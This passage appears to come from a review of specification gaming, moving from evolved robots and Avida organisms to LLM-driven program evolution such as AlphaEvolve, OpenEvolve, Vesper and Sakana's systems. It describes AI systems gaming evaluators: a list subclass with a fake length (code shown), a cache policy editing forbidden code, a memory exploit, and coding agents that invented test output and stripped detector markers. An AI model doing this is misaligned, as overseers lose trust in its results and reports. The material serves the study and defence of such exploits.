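One frequently repeated case has much weaker support. The list *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a genetic algorithm for classifying images that evolved a timing attack to infer each label from where the image was stored on the hard disk. Boing Boing repeats the claim almost word for word and adds no evidence. The list credits Ierymenko (2013), and its only original source is a Hacker News comment under an article about Microsoft's system for ranking employees. The comment is presumably a first-hand recollection, since the list names its writer as the author of the work. But the list cites no paper, code or measurements for this case, whereas it does for Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio.

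A program could classify images by how long they take to load, without examining any pixels. Suppose that all the images of one class are stored together on the disk and take 8 milliseconds to load on average, while those of the other class are stored further away and take 12. If individual times vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, a program that splits the images at 10 milliseconds labels 84% of them correctly.

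However, the program would need some way to sense the delay, such as a clock or a counter that runs while the file loads. If the evaluator reads the image into memory before it starts the program, the program can't detect the delay. Most operating systems also keep recently used files in memory, so the difference could disappear after the first generation unless the collection of images was very large. An experimenter could easily test the explanation by moving the files to new places on the disk and rerunning the same classifier. Without a record of such a test, the case is a plausible anecdote and should carry less weight than the published experiments.

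### When the unplanned regularity is safe to use

A suspicious result can also be correct. Babak Hodjat tested EC-Star, a platform that spreads evolutionary search over many computers, on the multiplexer problem, in which some inputs form an address that selects which other input to pass on. Lehman and colleagues recount that the system evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to solve the problem. Hodjat's team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they ran the smallest solution on every possible input, it was right each time.

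The solution relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules. As an illustration, a small multiplexer with two address inputs and four data inputs needs eight rules if each rule has to be correct on its own. Each of the four addresses needs one rule that outputs 1 when the selected input is 1, and another that outputs 0 when it is 0. If the software uses the first rule in the list that applies, five are enough. The first four cover the cases where the answer is 1, and a last rule with no conditions outputs 0 for everything else. Someone who expected eight rules would reasonably think that five could not work.

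Nobody had planned for the solution to depend on the order of its rules, or for the order of the food to reveal the answer. But the rule order is the same whenever that software runs the program, while the alternating meals were an accident of one experiment. Hodjat's team could also check all 64 possible inputs to this small multiplexer. That is rarely practical for larger problems, since a program with 40 binary inputs has about a trillion possible combinations. The solution would still fail in software that evaluates the rules in a different order, so its users need to know that the order matters.

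Laura Grabowski's digital organisms are harder to classify. They earned rewards for following a trail of nutrients and lost fitness for stepping off it, but they had no way to sense where the trail ended. The researchers expected even the best organisms to take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, and counting steps is a real ability, but the count works only on a trail of that length. If the researchers wanted organisms that could follow any trail, the fixed length leaked part of the answer, and testing the organism on a longer trail would show how much it had relied on that length.

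## Signalling and synchronisation between evolved individuals

Layzell's circuits picked up radio waves from computers that took no part in the experiment. Evolving individuals that share an environment can pick up information from each other in much the same way, but selection then acts on both the source of the information and its user. For such a channel to work, one individual must be able to change some state of its surroundings, such as a light, a memory cell or its own position, and another must be able to sense the change. Selection must also favour both the change and the response, or mutations will eventually break one of them.

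*Nectar of the Bots* (Fox and Bullock, 2022) cites the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that evolved because it alters another organism's behaviour, and that works because the response evolved too. This definition separates signals from cues, such as a poker player rubbing his nose when he bluffs.

The origin of signalling is hard to explain because signals and responses are each useless without the other. Quinn's *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001) describes two ways it could start. Animals often gain by watching each other, so a response to some ordinary behaviour can evolve first, and the behaviour can then change because of the response it gets. A signal can also exploit a response that exists for another reason. For example, male water mites of one species court by shaking their legs, and some biologists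 think the vibration triggers the response that females use to find prey.

In both explanations, either the sender's or the receiver's behaviour is useful before any communication occurs. Most earlier simulations could not show this, because programmers gave their agents signals that served only to communicate and a separate sense for receiving them.

### Communication by movement

Quinn's agents were simulated wheeled robots with only eight infrared proximity sensors and two motors. The sensors had a range of just under 5 cm and could not detect which way another robot was facing. Two robots started within sensor range of each other and had ten seconds to move 25 cm together without colliding or losing contact. One had to lead and the other follow, but the set-up did not assign these roles.

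Both robots in a pair received the same score, so they had no conflict of interest. The score rose with the distance they covered and fell if they drifted out of range. Quinn also multiplied it by a collision penalty, 1 − c/11, where c is the number of collisions, so ten collisions left a pair with one eleventh of its points. He tested each robot 90 times with different partners, in populations of 180, for 2,000 generations. Twenty-seven of the 30 runs produced robots that consistently scored above 0.975 out of 1.

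In the run that Quinn analysed most closely, both robots begin by turning anticlockwise. The first to face its partner drives up close and shuffles back and forth. When the second robot comes round and finds its partner so near, it backs away, and the first one follows it for the rest of the trial. The two robots have identical neural networks, so their roles depend on which of them finishes turning first. (From a minority of starting positions they finish at almost the same time, and a more complicated procedure decides.)

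Quinn then examined the network to check that the shuffling caused the retreat. The network uses only two of the eight sensors. If the sensor in front of the left wheel is fully active for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses. If the front right sensor becomes active before that happens, the robot drives forward. A robot that is still turning therefore reverses only when its partner is extremely close.

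This behaviour originated in the early generations. Between about generations 20 and 50, the robots drove straight ahead, which earned them some points before they lost each other. Over the next 50 generations they evolved to stop or turn when something was near, so two robots heading towards each other got stuck, each edging forward and backing off.

By generation 110, some robots backed away after being stuck for a while. Their partners could then drive forward again, so they followed. At first only one type of robot could do this, and only when its partner belonged to the other type. The two types coexisted until about generation 370, and the finished behaviour took roughly another 1,000 generations to evolve.

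The collision penalty helped give rise to the signal because it favoured the avoidance behaviour that left robots stuck face to face. But the robots responded to how close they were to each other, and neither could detect when the other lost points.

Fox and Bullock call Quinn's work perhaps the most seminal in its area, but ask whether the robots communicated or merely coordinated, and what one conveyed to the other. These are fair questions about the origins of language, but they matter less for unintended channels, because the approach and the retreat evolved together and each depends on the other. That meets Maynard Smith and Harper's definition of a signal, even if the approach means only "I am in position".

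### Lights that gave away the food

Quinn's robots shared every reward, but a robot that reveals something useful to a competitor can lose by doing so. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) compared the two situations by simulating colonies of ten robots in an arena 3 m square, with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by the colour of the paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on, without penalty, a blue light that the others could see. At most eight robots fitted around the food, so attracting others to it was a disadvantage.

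A later experiment shows how the light first became informative. In 2009 Mitri, Floreano and Keller forced robots to light up at random half the time (*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*). Once the robots had evolved to stay at the food, more light came from the food than from elsewhere. If eight of the ten robots are feeding, on average four lights shine at the food and one somewhere else. After generation 9 the robots were reliably attracted to blue light. The light was a cue, since its timing was random and no robot could have evolved to send it.

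Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light revealed. They divided a robot's view into four quadrants, ranked them by brightness, and recorded how often the food lay in each. If those shares are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H reaches its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant. The index of information, I = (1.39 − H)/1.39, runs from 0 to 1.

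The team then let the robots' use of the light evolve, with selection acting on unrelated individuals. Information rose to a peak of about 0.12 at generation 16. For example, information would be 0.12 if the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time, rather than the 25% expected by chance, and was equally likely to be in any of the others. Feeding robots now attracted competitors, and the robots evolved to light up less, especially near the food. Information fell steeply until generation 46.

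Robots never stopped lighting up near the food entirely. As the light became a less reliable sign of food, other robots responded to it less. Lighting up at the food then did a robot less harm, so selection against it weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third of the robots avoided blue light, although the average across all robots was still a slight attraction to it.

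Mitri and colleagues tested whether robots kept lighting up near the food because of a constant supply of new mutations. When they cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250, robots lit up a third less often near the food, but more robots gathered there and the amount of information stayed about the same. Lehman and colleagues also mention robots that hid their light behind the food, but the only source for this is a personal communication.

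### Kinship and false signals

Whether the light helped or misled other robots depended on who benefited. The 2007 experiment varied whether colonies consisted of clones or unrelated robots, and whether the software bred from the best individuals or the best colonies. Each of the four combinations ran 20 times for 500 generations, with 100 colonies in each run. The team also evolved colonies with disabled lights for comparison.

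| Colony members | Selection among | What evolved | Food gathering compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Light near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Individuals | Similar signals, but much less light at the poison | Better |
| Unrelated robots | Colonies | Similar signals, but much less light at the poison | Better |
| Unrelated robots | Individuals | Light far from the food | Worse |

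Kinship affects whether selection favours signalling. Suppose a robot lights up at the food and loses 10 points because of crowding, while each of its nine companions gains 5. If all ten are clones, the group shares the same genes and gains a net 35 points. If they are unrelated and selection compares individuals, the robot loses 10 points while its competitors gain 45 in total.

Among unrelated robots that competed as individuals, the light became deceptive. In all 20 runs robots tended to light up when far from the food, and in 17 the others were still attracted to the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved early, when robots lit up at random and the food was the brightest place. Later robots could exploit this response to draw competitors away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following the light was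 no longer beneficial.

The 2007 result concerns light far from the food in general, so it does not quite show that the robots sent false signals at the poison. The 2009 experiment compared light near the food with light near the poison. From generation 52 on, robots were less likely to light up near the food, mainly because they had reduced their signalling most there.

An established signal is hard to change. Among clones under colony selection, those that lit up at the food scored about 260 points on average, while those that lit up at the poison scored 197. Yet no colony switched from signalling at the poison to signalling at the food in the last 200 generations. A mutant that lit up at the food would drive away companions that had evolved to avoid the light.

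In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller traced a similar difference to the first few generations. Robots in all 20 populations evolved to show one colour at the food, and in nine populations they also showed a second colour while searching. The populations had identical surroundings and rules, but they began to diverge within ten generations because different mutations happened to arise. Blocking the second colour reduced performance in the nine populations that used it and had no effect in the other 11. Blocking a suspected channel is a good test of whether individuals depend on it.

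The populations with one signal scored higher than the others when tested among their own members (0.196 against 0.168), but lower in mixed groups with robots from other populations (0.111 against 0.14). An experimenter who tested each population only with its own members would have picked the wrong one for a competition.

### Synchronised flashing in Avida

*Evolution of Distributed Behavior* (Knoester, 2011), a Michigan State University dissertation, describes Avida organisms that evolved to flash in unison, as some fireflies do. Knoester gave the organisms a signalling channel by adding an instruction that sends a flash message to all of an organism's neighbours, and others that let an organism check whether it has received a flash and how long ago. He also rewarded synchrony directly. The experiment shows how organisms can synchronise when they are given a channel, but it provides little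 evidence about how likely they are to create one themselves.

Selection acted on 400 groups, each with space for 25 genetically identical organisms. The software added organisms to a group one at a time at random moments, so they started out of step. Avida measures time in updates, and in these runs an organism executed about five instructions per update. Every 200 updates, the software copied the better groups over the worse ones. No organism could reproduce by itself, so none could benefit by harming its group.

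The fitness function looked only at the last 50 updates of each period. If U organisms flashed and U was less than 25, the group scored 1 + U. Once all 25 flashed, it scored

F = 1 + U + (C_max − C_mean)²

where C_max is the largest number of flashes in any one update and C_mean is the average number per update. If every organism flashes once and all do so in the same update, C_max is 25, C_mean is 0.5, and the score is about 626. If the same 25 flashes all fall in different updates, the score is about 26.

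After 500 rounds of group selection, the average difference between C_max and C_mean approached 20 out of a possible 24.5. Some groups synchronised perfectly. Knoester reports averages over 30 runs but no success rate for individual runs. The result was about the same whether flashing used many resources or few, and whether organisms could tell how long ago a flash had arrived or not. Random loss of up to 20% of messages made no significant difference, but losses of 40% or 80% reduced synchrony.

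To find the mechanism, Knoester isolated an organism from one of the best runs and sent it a single artificial flash at different times in its life. Without an incoming flash, it flashed after 65 cycles. Receiving a flash at some early moments made it flash sooner, while receiving one somewhat later delayed it. After about cycle 108, an incoming flash had no effect on its rhythm.

The program made these adjustments with two instructions. One returned the organism to the state it had at birth, and the other jumped to a point in the code that depended on the organism's age and the time since the last flash. Organisms that adjust this way gradually synchronise their flashes. In one group, all 25 organisms ended up flashing every 19 updates. Knoester notes that the strategy resembles mathematical models of fireflies.

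He then rewarded groups for spreading their flashes out. The largest number of simultaneous flashes fell from 25 to about 6. Spread-out flashing evolved faster when 80% of the messages were lost than when none were, because the random losses helped break up the rhythm.

### Finding neighbours by their code

In another of Knoester's experiments, organisms could send messages but coordinated in another way. Groups of 25 had to elect a leader, which required at least 95% of the organisms to store the same member's identification number. Messages alone did not produce an election in the average group. Knoester then arranged each group so that every organism could face every other, and added two instructions. One read the identification number of the neighbour an organism faced. The other turned an organism until it faced a neighbour whose code contained a particular label, a short run of instructions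 that do nothing by themselves.

The average group now elected just under three leaders in 100 updates, and the best group elected nine, yet most of the messages carried no identification number. Organisms in the best group all turned towards and chose a neighbour with a certain label, which exactly one organism had at each election. Knoester considered this method unsuitable for a real computer network because it relied on mutation to keep producing a single organism with the label. For the same reason, the label is perhaps closer to a cue than to a signal.

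Tierra's parasites used similar patterns to find their hosts. Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that a jump instruction in Tierra is followed by a pattern rather than a memory address. The pattern is made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, which can be written as 0 and 1. The system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern and continues running from there. A jump followed by 0001, for example, goes to the nearest 1110.

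A parasite that has lost its copying routine may still have the jump that used to call it. The jump searches for the routine's label, 1110, which is missing from the parasite, so the search continues into the surrounding memory. If a neighbour still has the routine and its label, the jump lands there and the neighbour's code copies the parasite. The parasite cannot reproduce if no host is within the search limit.

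The parasite uses the label as a cue, but the label evolved no special function for the parasite, since the host needs it for its own jumps. Ray reports that programs immune to parasites then appeared, followed by parasites that got around the immunity. Other programs used the parasites' activity to reproduce themselves and drove the parasites extinct. The descendants of these programs could reproduce only in groups, which cheats later invaded.

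Ray borrowed this way of addressing from biological molecules, which find each other by matching shapes. He wanted a machine language that could evolve, because a random change to an ordinary program almost always breaks it. He also expected the instruction set and operating system to determine which relationships, including parasitism, could arise between programs. The channel was therefore less accidental than the radio or the genome labels, although the parasites themselves evolved and were not written by a programmer.

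### The secret handshake

Individuals can also recognise each other by their opening moves, a strategy game theorists call a secret handshake. None of the experiments above evolved one, but a small model shows how it could spread. Two players play 50 rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a population where everyone always defects, each player earns 50 points per game.

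Now suppose a mutant opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate. If its partner makes the same three moves, the mutant cooperates from then on, and otherwise it defects. Against an ordinary defector it earns 48 points, so the opening costs it 2. Against another mutant it earns 7 in the opening and 141 afterwards, or 148 in total. A defector earns 58 against a mutant. If a share q of the population are mutants and players meet at random, the mutants do better when

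148q + 48(1 − q) > 58q + 50(1 − q)

which requires q to be greater than about 2.2%. A single mutant in a large population is therefore at a disadvantage, and the handshake can spread only if chance or kinship brings several carriers together.

A player can exploit the handshake by copying the opening moves and then always defecting. It earns 242 points if the other player keeps cooperating, but only 58 if the other player stops cooperating after the first defection. So players can use the opening to recognise partners, but it does not guarantee how those partners will behave afterwards. Co-evolving players could use this kind of recognition to collude.

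### Penalties as signals and clocks

A penalty also changes an individual's state at a time determined by that individual's behaviour, so it could meet the first condition for a channel without anyone intending it. It is less certain that other individuals could sense the change. An Avida organism cannot automatically tell whether the cell it faces is occupied, so it might not notice that a safeguard had removed its neighbour. Ofria's system paused at every mutation, but if such a pause stops every organism at once, organisms that can count only their own instructions cannot detect it.

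None of the experiments cited here documents digital organisms using an imposed penalty, pause or kill rule to signal or synchronise. The nearest case is another of Knoester's tasks, in which a group of 25 had to agree on the identification number of one member. Each time the group agreed, the software killed that member and replaced it with a new organism with a different number, and the group had to agree again. The death marked the start of a new round, but it was part of the task and not a punishment.

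At first the average group reached about one agreement in 800 updates, and the best reached two. Knoester then added random deaths, about 20 per group over the same period. (That implies a 2.5% chance per update, although he gives 0.025%.) With these deaths, the best groups reached three to four agreements. He concluded that frequent deaths made it easier for organisms to evolve the ability to sense the start of a round.

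This is an inference from the scores, and one of his later results leaves room for doubt. His outline of the best evolved program has no step that checks for a death. Each organism keeps rereading its own number and its messages, so the group might recover from a death without detecting it.

Penalties can also shape an existing communication channel. When Knoester wanted a population to spread the largest identification number by message, more than half of the messages contained no valid number. He took away 75% of an organism's merit whenever it sent such a message. This penalty, combined with placing offspring next to their parents, worked well, and in one run 98.3% of messages carried the largest number. In a similar run, the organisms evolved not to reproduce until they had received a number larger than their own. A neighbour's message therefore triggered reproduction, and the penalty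 only helped to make messages reliable.

A risk of death can affect when organisms perform a task, even if they don't communicate or notice what happens to their neighbours. In *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*, Goldsby (2011) gave some Avida tasks a chance of killing the organism that performed them. Organisms evolved to do the riskier task later in life, presumably because they lose fewer potential offspring if they die late.

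If an organism signals by being killed, the signal must benefit others that carry the same genes, because the dead leave no further offspring. Avida organisms can evolve to die for their relatives. In *More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014), organisms could explode and kill unrelated neighbours. The researchers supplied an instruction that let organisms detect whether relatives filled less than a chosen share of the surrounding cells. Organisms that used this information killed more competitors per explosion and outcompeted those without it. They used death as a weapon, and their information came from the supplied instruction, not from other organisms' deaths.

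How much a visible penalty could reveal is easy to calculate. Suppose an organism breaks a rule whenever it has found food and obeys otherwise, that both states are equally likely, and that a penalty always follows an offence. A neighbour observes whether the penalty occurred, but is wrong 10% of the time. With an error rate e, each observation carries

I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For e = 0.1 this gives about 0.53 bits. If the neighbour takes three independent readings and goes with the majority, it is wrong 2.8% of the time and gets about 0.82 bits. If the organism finds food only one time in ten, a single reading carries about 0.21 bits.

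These figures measure how much information could get through, but selection must still favour using the channel. The offender is penalised while its neighbour gets the information, which is the same conflict the robots had over their lights. Unrelated competitors would be expected to hide their offences or commit misleading ones.

A penalty could synchronise organisms even if they never observed each other. For example, a rule might hold every offender until the next multiple of 100 cycles. If one organism offends at cycle 130 and another at 171, both restart at cycle 200, which removes the 41-cycle gap between them. If they offend at 195 and 236 instead, they restart at 200 and 300. But if each runs for 60 cycles before offending again, the first offends at 260 and is held until 300, when the second also restarts.

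The shared release time synchronises the offenders. If the rule instead held each offender for 100 cycles from its own offence, the first pair would restart at 230 and 271, still 41 cycles apart.

Organisms would evolve to use this clock only if they gained more by acting together than they lost by waiting. Suppose that working in step multiplies an organism's reward by s. An organism that works for 60 cycles and waits for 40 receives 0.6s times the reward of an obedient organism, so it benefits if s is greater than about 1.67. A mutant that works for 95 cycles before it offends benefits if s is greater than about 1.05. Selection would therefore push the offence towards the end of the interval, where the penalty is only a weak deterrent.

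A single offender would still have no other offender to work with. If s is 2, partners meet at random and offenders wait for 5 cycles in every 100, offending is an advantage only when more than about 5% of the population does it. In groups of clones like Knoester's, every partner would carry the same mutation, so this barrier would disappear. Holding each offender for a fixed time after its own offence would remove the common clock, but a neighbour that could see the penalty would still get the half a bit of information.

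## Exploits when language models write the mutations

Avida and GenProg change programs without regard to what the code does. In evolution driven by a large language model (LLM), the model proposes the changes. Its training text includes a great deal of code, so its edits usually run and often make sense. An evaluator still scores the new programs and the best scorers still become parents, so the older kinds of exploit remain possible, but the LLM can also write a complete exploit in a single mutation.

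### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The user supplies a few simple starting programs and an evaluator. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve puts some of the better-scoring programs into a prompt with the user's advice, and an LLM writes modified versions. The evaluator scores these, and AlphaEvolve draws on the higher-scoring ones for later prompts.

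FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of LLM samples. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files, which can be hundreds of lines long, and thousands of samples are enough.

Georgiev's team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, such as packing shapes or finding functions with extreme properties. They mostly evolved programs that search for a solution rather than output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and is scored on the best one it finds. One slow call to the LLM can therefore start a numerical search that goes through millions of candidates with little compute.

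This arrangement runs two searches against the same evaluator. The LLM can write code that exploits a weak check, and the numerical search can find a weak check that nothing in the code refers to, much as Punch's search found stacked carbon atoms.

### A list with a false length

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment had a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve could not modify. Exploits were still a frequent cause of failure. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had invented its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

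The study does not print the program, but a few lines of Python are enough to do this:

```python
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1_000_000

def solve():
    return LongList([(0, 0)])
```

Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible under some constraint, and the evaluator uses `len(solve())` as the score. A program could return a `LongList`, a subclass of `list` whose `__len__` method returns a million, and score a million with only one point. Checking `isinstance(output, list)` would not catch this, because Python counts a `LongList` as a list, but the stricter test `type(output) is list` would.

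Locking the evaluator did not prevent this because the evaluator has to handle an object that the candidate built. When it measures the object's length, Python runs the candidate's own `__len__` function, so part of the scoring runs in code that evolution can change.

Blind mutation would be very unlikely to produce this exploit. The class doesn't improve the program's score until it has a working `__len__` function and the program returns an instance of it, so selection can't build on partial versions. GenProg only rearranges existing instructions, so it could not have written the exploit unless the pieces were already in the program. An LLM can write the whole exploit in one edit, since classes that redefine `__len__` are common in Python code.

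An LLM that can read the evaluator might also recognise that a check is missing. The user's remark does not establish that this happened here, because a model can produce such a class without representing the weakness, and the evaluator would still reward it.

### Conditions tested only at certain points

In the mathematical searches, Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that replaced a condition on every point with a test at selected points. Suppose a function g must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

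g(x) = −sin²(100πx)

is exactly zero at all 101 test points and negative everywhere between them. It passes, although it breaks the condition almost everywhere. Testing ten times as many points would catch this function but not −sin²(1000πx).

A safer test also limits how steep the function can be. If neighbouring test points are h apart, no point is further than h/2 from a test point. If the slope never exceeds M in size, the function can fall by at most Mh/2 between tests, so a value of at least Mh/2 at every test point guarantees that it is never negative. With M = 10 and h = 0.01, the required margin is 0.05. The test will also reject some valid functions that come close to zero.

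Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models. They do not say how often either kind of exploit occurred.

### When no answer counted as success

Google DeepMind researchers ran into a different fault when they used AlphaEvolve in work on misuse of Gemini, the company's language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve to design probes and, separately, to improve the prompts that generate jailbreaks, which are disguised requests meant to get past such defences.

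In early runs of the search for jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced extremely long jailbreaks that crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted the missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by changing the metric to count missing responses as failures. GenProg's deletion of files had exposed the same kind of fault, because its evaluator also counted a missing result as a good one.

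The search for probes was noisy because a probe's error depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came from lucky starts. If all 2,500 designs were equally good and luck followed a normal distribution, the top scorer would be about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Averaging each design over four random starts would halve that lead but take four times as much training. The team used several starts per design but does not say how many.

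### A cache policy that discarded nothing

The most fully documented case involves the key-value cache, a language model's working memory. While the model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word). The cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so engineers look for eviction policies, which are rules for discarding the less useful entries.

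In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved policies for removing tokens from a language model's KV cache. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve. Each policy scores every token and returns the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator then tests how well the language model answers questions from RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. Discarding tokens normally lowers the result, so the best possible policy by this measure discards nothing.

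Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. The model with its full cache scored 95.7. Poudel and colleagues found this suspiciously close, inspected the tokens and discovered that both policies kept all of them. The fault was in the last line of the selection function:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # original
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # evolved
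```

The function `argpartition` rearranges all the positions so that those of the k highest-scoring tokens come last, and `[-k:]` selects them. Without `[-k:]`, the policy returns every position. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, it returns all 4,096 positions instead of about 491.

The evaluator had never compared the number of tokens kept with the number allowed. Poudel and colleagues added the missing check, which amounts to one line:

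```python
assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget
```

They also made the evaluator classify a violation as invalid output instead of giving it a low score. Finally, they restored the missing ending in both evolved policies and retested them. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the project's best policy and 70.6 for the best existing method in the same test.

The exploit had hidden a 41-point gap between two policies that had seemed equal. If a policy keeps every token, how it scores them doesn't affect its fitness, so later mutations can damage the scoring without being selected against. That may be how one policy came to score only 27.0 after the repair, though Poudel and colleagues do not trace its history.

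The same deletion appeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations, this time in code that the LLM was not supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the part it could edit, and the selection function was outside that part. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the software that applied the edits did not enforce them.

At iteration 1073, this run's best program scored 90.7 in the second stage of testing, close to the project's best policy, and the search seemed to have found the same useful signals independently. By iteration 1264, the search had replaced it with a program that lacked the `[-k:]` and did nothing, yet scored 95.6. Poudel and colleagues discarded the later program and reported the earlier one. They add that a single completed run cannot show whether the discovery was more than luck.

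### Two cases from Sakana AI

Exploits appeared in two systems built by Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, in 2025. One, the AI CUDA Engineer, evolved kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and rewarded those that ran fast and gave the right output. The company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. After outside programmers tested some of the kernels and questioned the figures, Sakana acknowledged that some kernels had avoided the correctness check through a memory exploit in the evaluation code.

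An evaluator can leak answers through memory if it computes the correct result first and then releases the memory that held it. A kernel that requests space for its output may receive the same block, with the correct result still in it. If the kernel returns that block untouched, it passes the check and finishes almost instantly.

Sakana's other system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. Some agents falsely reported running tests and invented the output. The developers tried to evolve agents without this fault, using markers in the log to distinguish real tool use from invented output. One agent removed the markers, so the detector missed the invented output and gave the agent a perfect score, although it had not fixed the fault. Eurisko's H59 had similarly earned credit by altering the record used to assign credit.

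### A critique agent that checks the evaluator

Many AlphaEvolve users do not write their own evaluators. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied, an LLM assistant drafts the starting program and the evaluation function from the user's description. One participant complained that updating a single function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code", so the evaluator can contain errors before evolution begins.

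The interface has two defences at this stage. Users can run the evaluator on a test program and look at the scores and pictures it produces. A critique agent, another LLM, also checks the set-up for patterns that led to past exploits. The AlphaEvolve team collected these patterns during development and wrote them into the agent's prompt.

A review at this stage takes little effort because it happens only once per experiment. A run, by contrast, can last for days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, which is too many for anyone to read. But the reviewer sees the evaluator before any exploit exists, and its prompt covers only the kinds of exploit that the developers have already encountered. For example, a warning about empty output does not cover a list with a false length.

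Participants found the critique agent helpful, and Bäuerle and colleagues call it a valuable safety net, but they also report that exploits remained common during runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The researchers report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or cost for the agent, and did not compare experiments with and without it. They acknowledge that the evidence for such tools is limited. The mathematicians usually started with short runs, looked at the resulting constructions, tightened the evaluator and started again.

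### Vesper's inspector

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system from the Japanese company NEC. Vesper replaces the single LLM call with a coding agent, an LLM that can read files, run programs and correct its own errors before it submits a candidate. After the evaluator scores the candidate, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not let flagged candidates become parents.

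The test problem was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358, against a human record of 2.6340. Simple geometry sets a ceiling. The circles' total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, cannot exceed 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of 26 radii is at most 26 times the sum of their squares, so

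sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Without the inspector, Vesper's best raw score was above 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues removed scores above 3 from these runs before comparing results.

Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens each. The agent that wrote the candidates used either GPT-5.2-Codex or the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and the inspector always used the cheaper model. In some runs, the agent could also consult a database of earlier trials. The table gives averages over the two runs, except for the best scores, which are the higher of the two.

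| Model writing candidates | Database | Candidates with inspector | Flagged | Candidates without inspector | Best score with / without inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 452 | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 742 | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% | 110 | 2.62721 / 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 90 | 2.61232 / 2.63598 |

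Once the impossible scores are removed, the figures from Ishibashi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that inspection improved results with the stronger model. The best score was the same with and without the inspector in one comparison and lower with it in the other. Rejecting scores above 3 at the end worked at least as well for this problem, though few problems have such a convenient upper limit.

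The main drawback of the inspector is that runs produce fewer candidates. With the stronger model and no database, adding the inspector reduced the number of candidates per run by about a quarter, and each candidate took about 29,000 more tokens. Ishibashi and colleagues estimate $391 per run with or without the inspector, because they price every token at the stronger model's rate of $9.77 per million. At the inspector's rate of $1.05 per million, 29,000 tokens would cost about three cents, so inspection would look much cheaper under a budget set in dollars.

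The paper reports neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate for the inspector, since nobody independently labelled the candidates. The inspector flagged none of the roughly 380 candidates that the cheaper model wrote, so it raised no false alarms there. In the four inspected runs with the stronger model, no impossible score survived, so the inspector missed no exploits of the crudest kind.

A subtler exploit could have escaped both the inspector and the ceiling. The gap between the human record and AlphaEvolve's result is 0.0018, or about 0.00007 for each of the 26 circles. If an evaluator ignored overlaps of twice that size, a candidate could appear to beat the record by enlarging every circle slightly. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but it would not show up in the scores or the flags.

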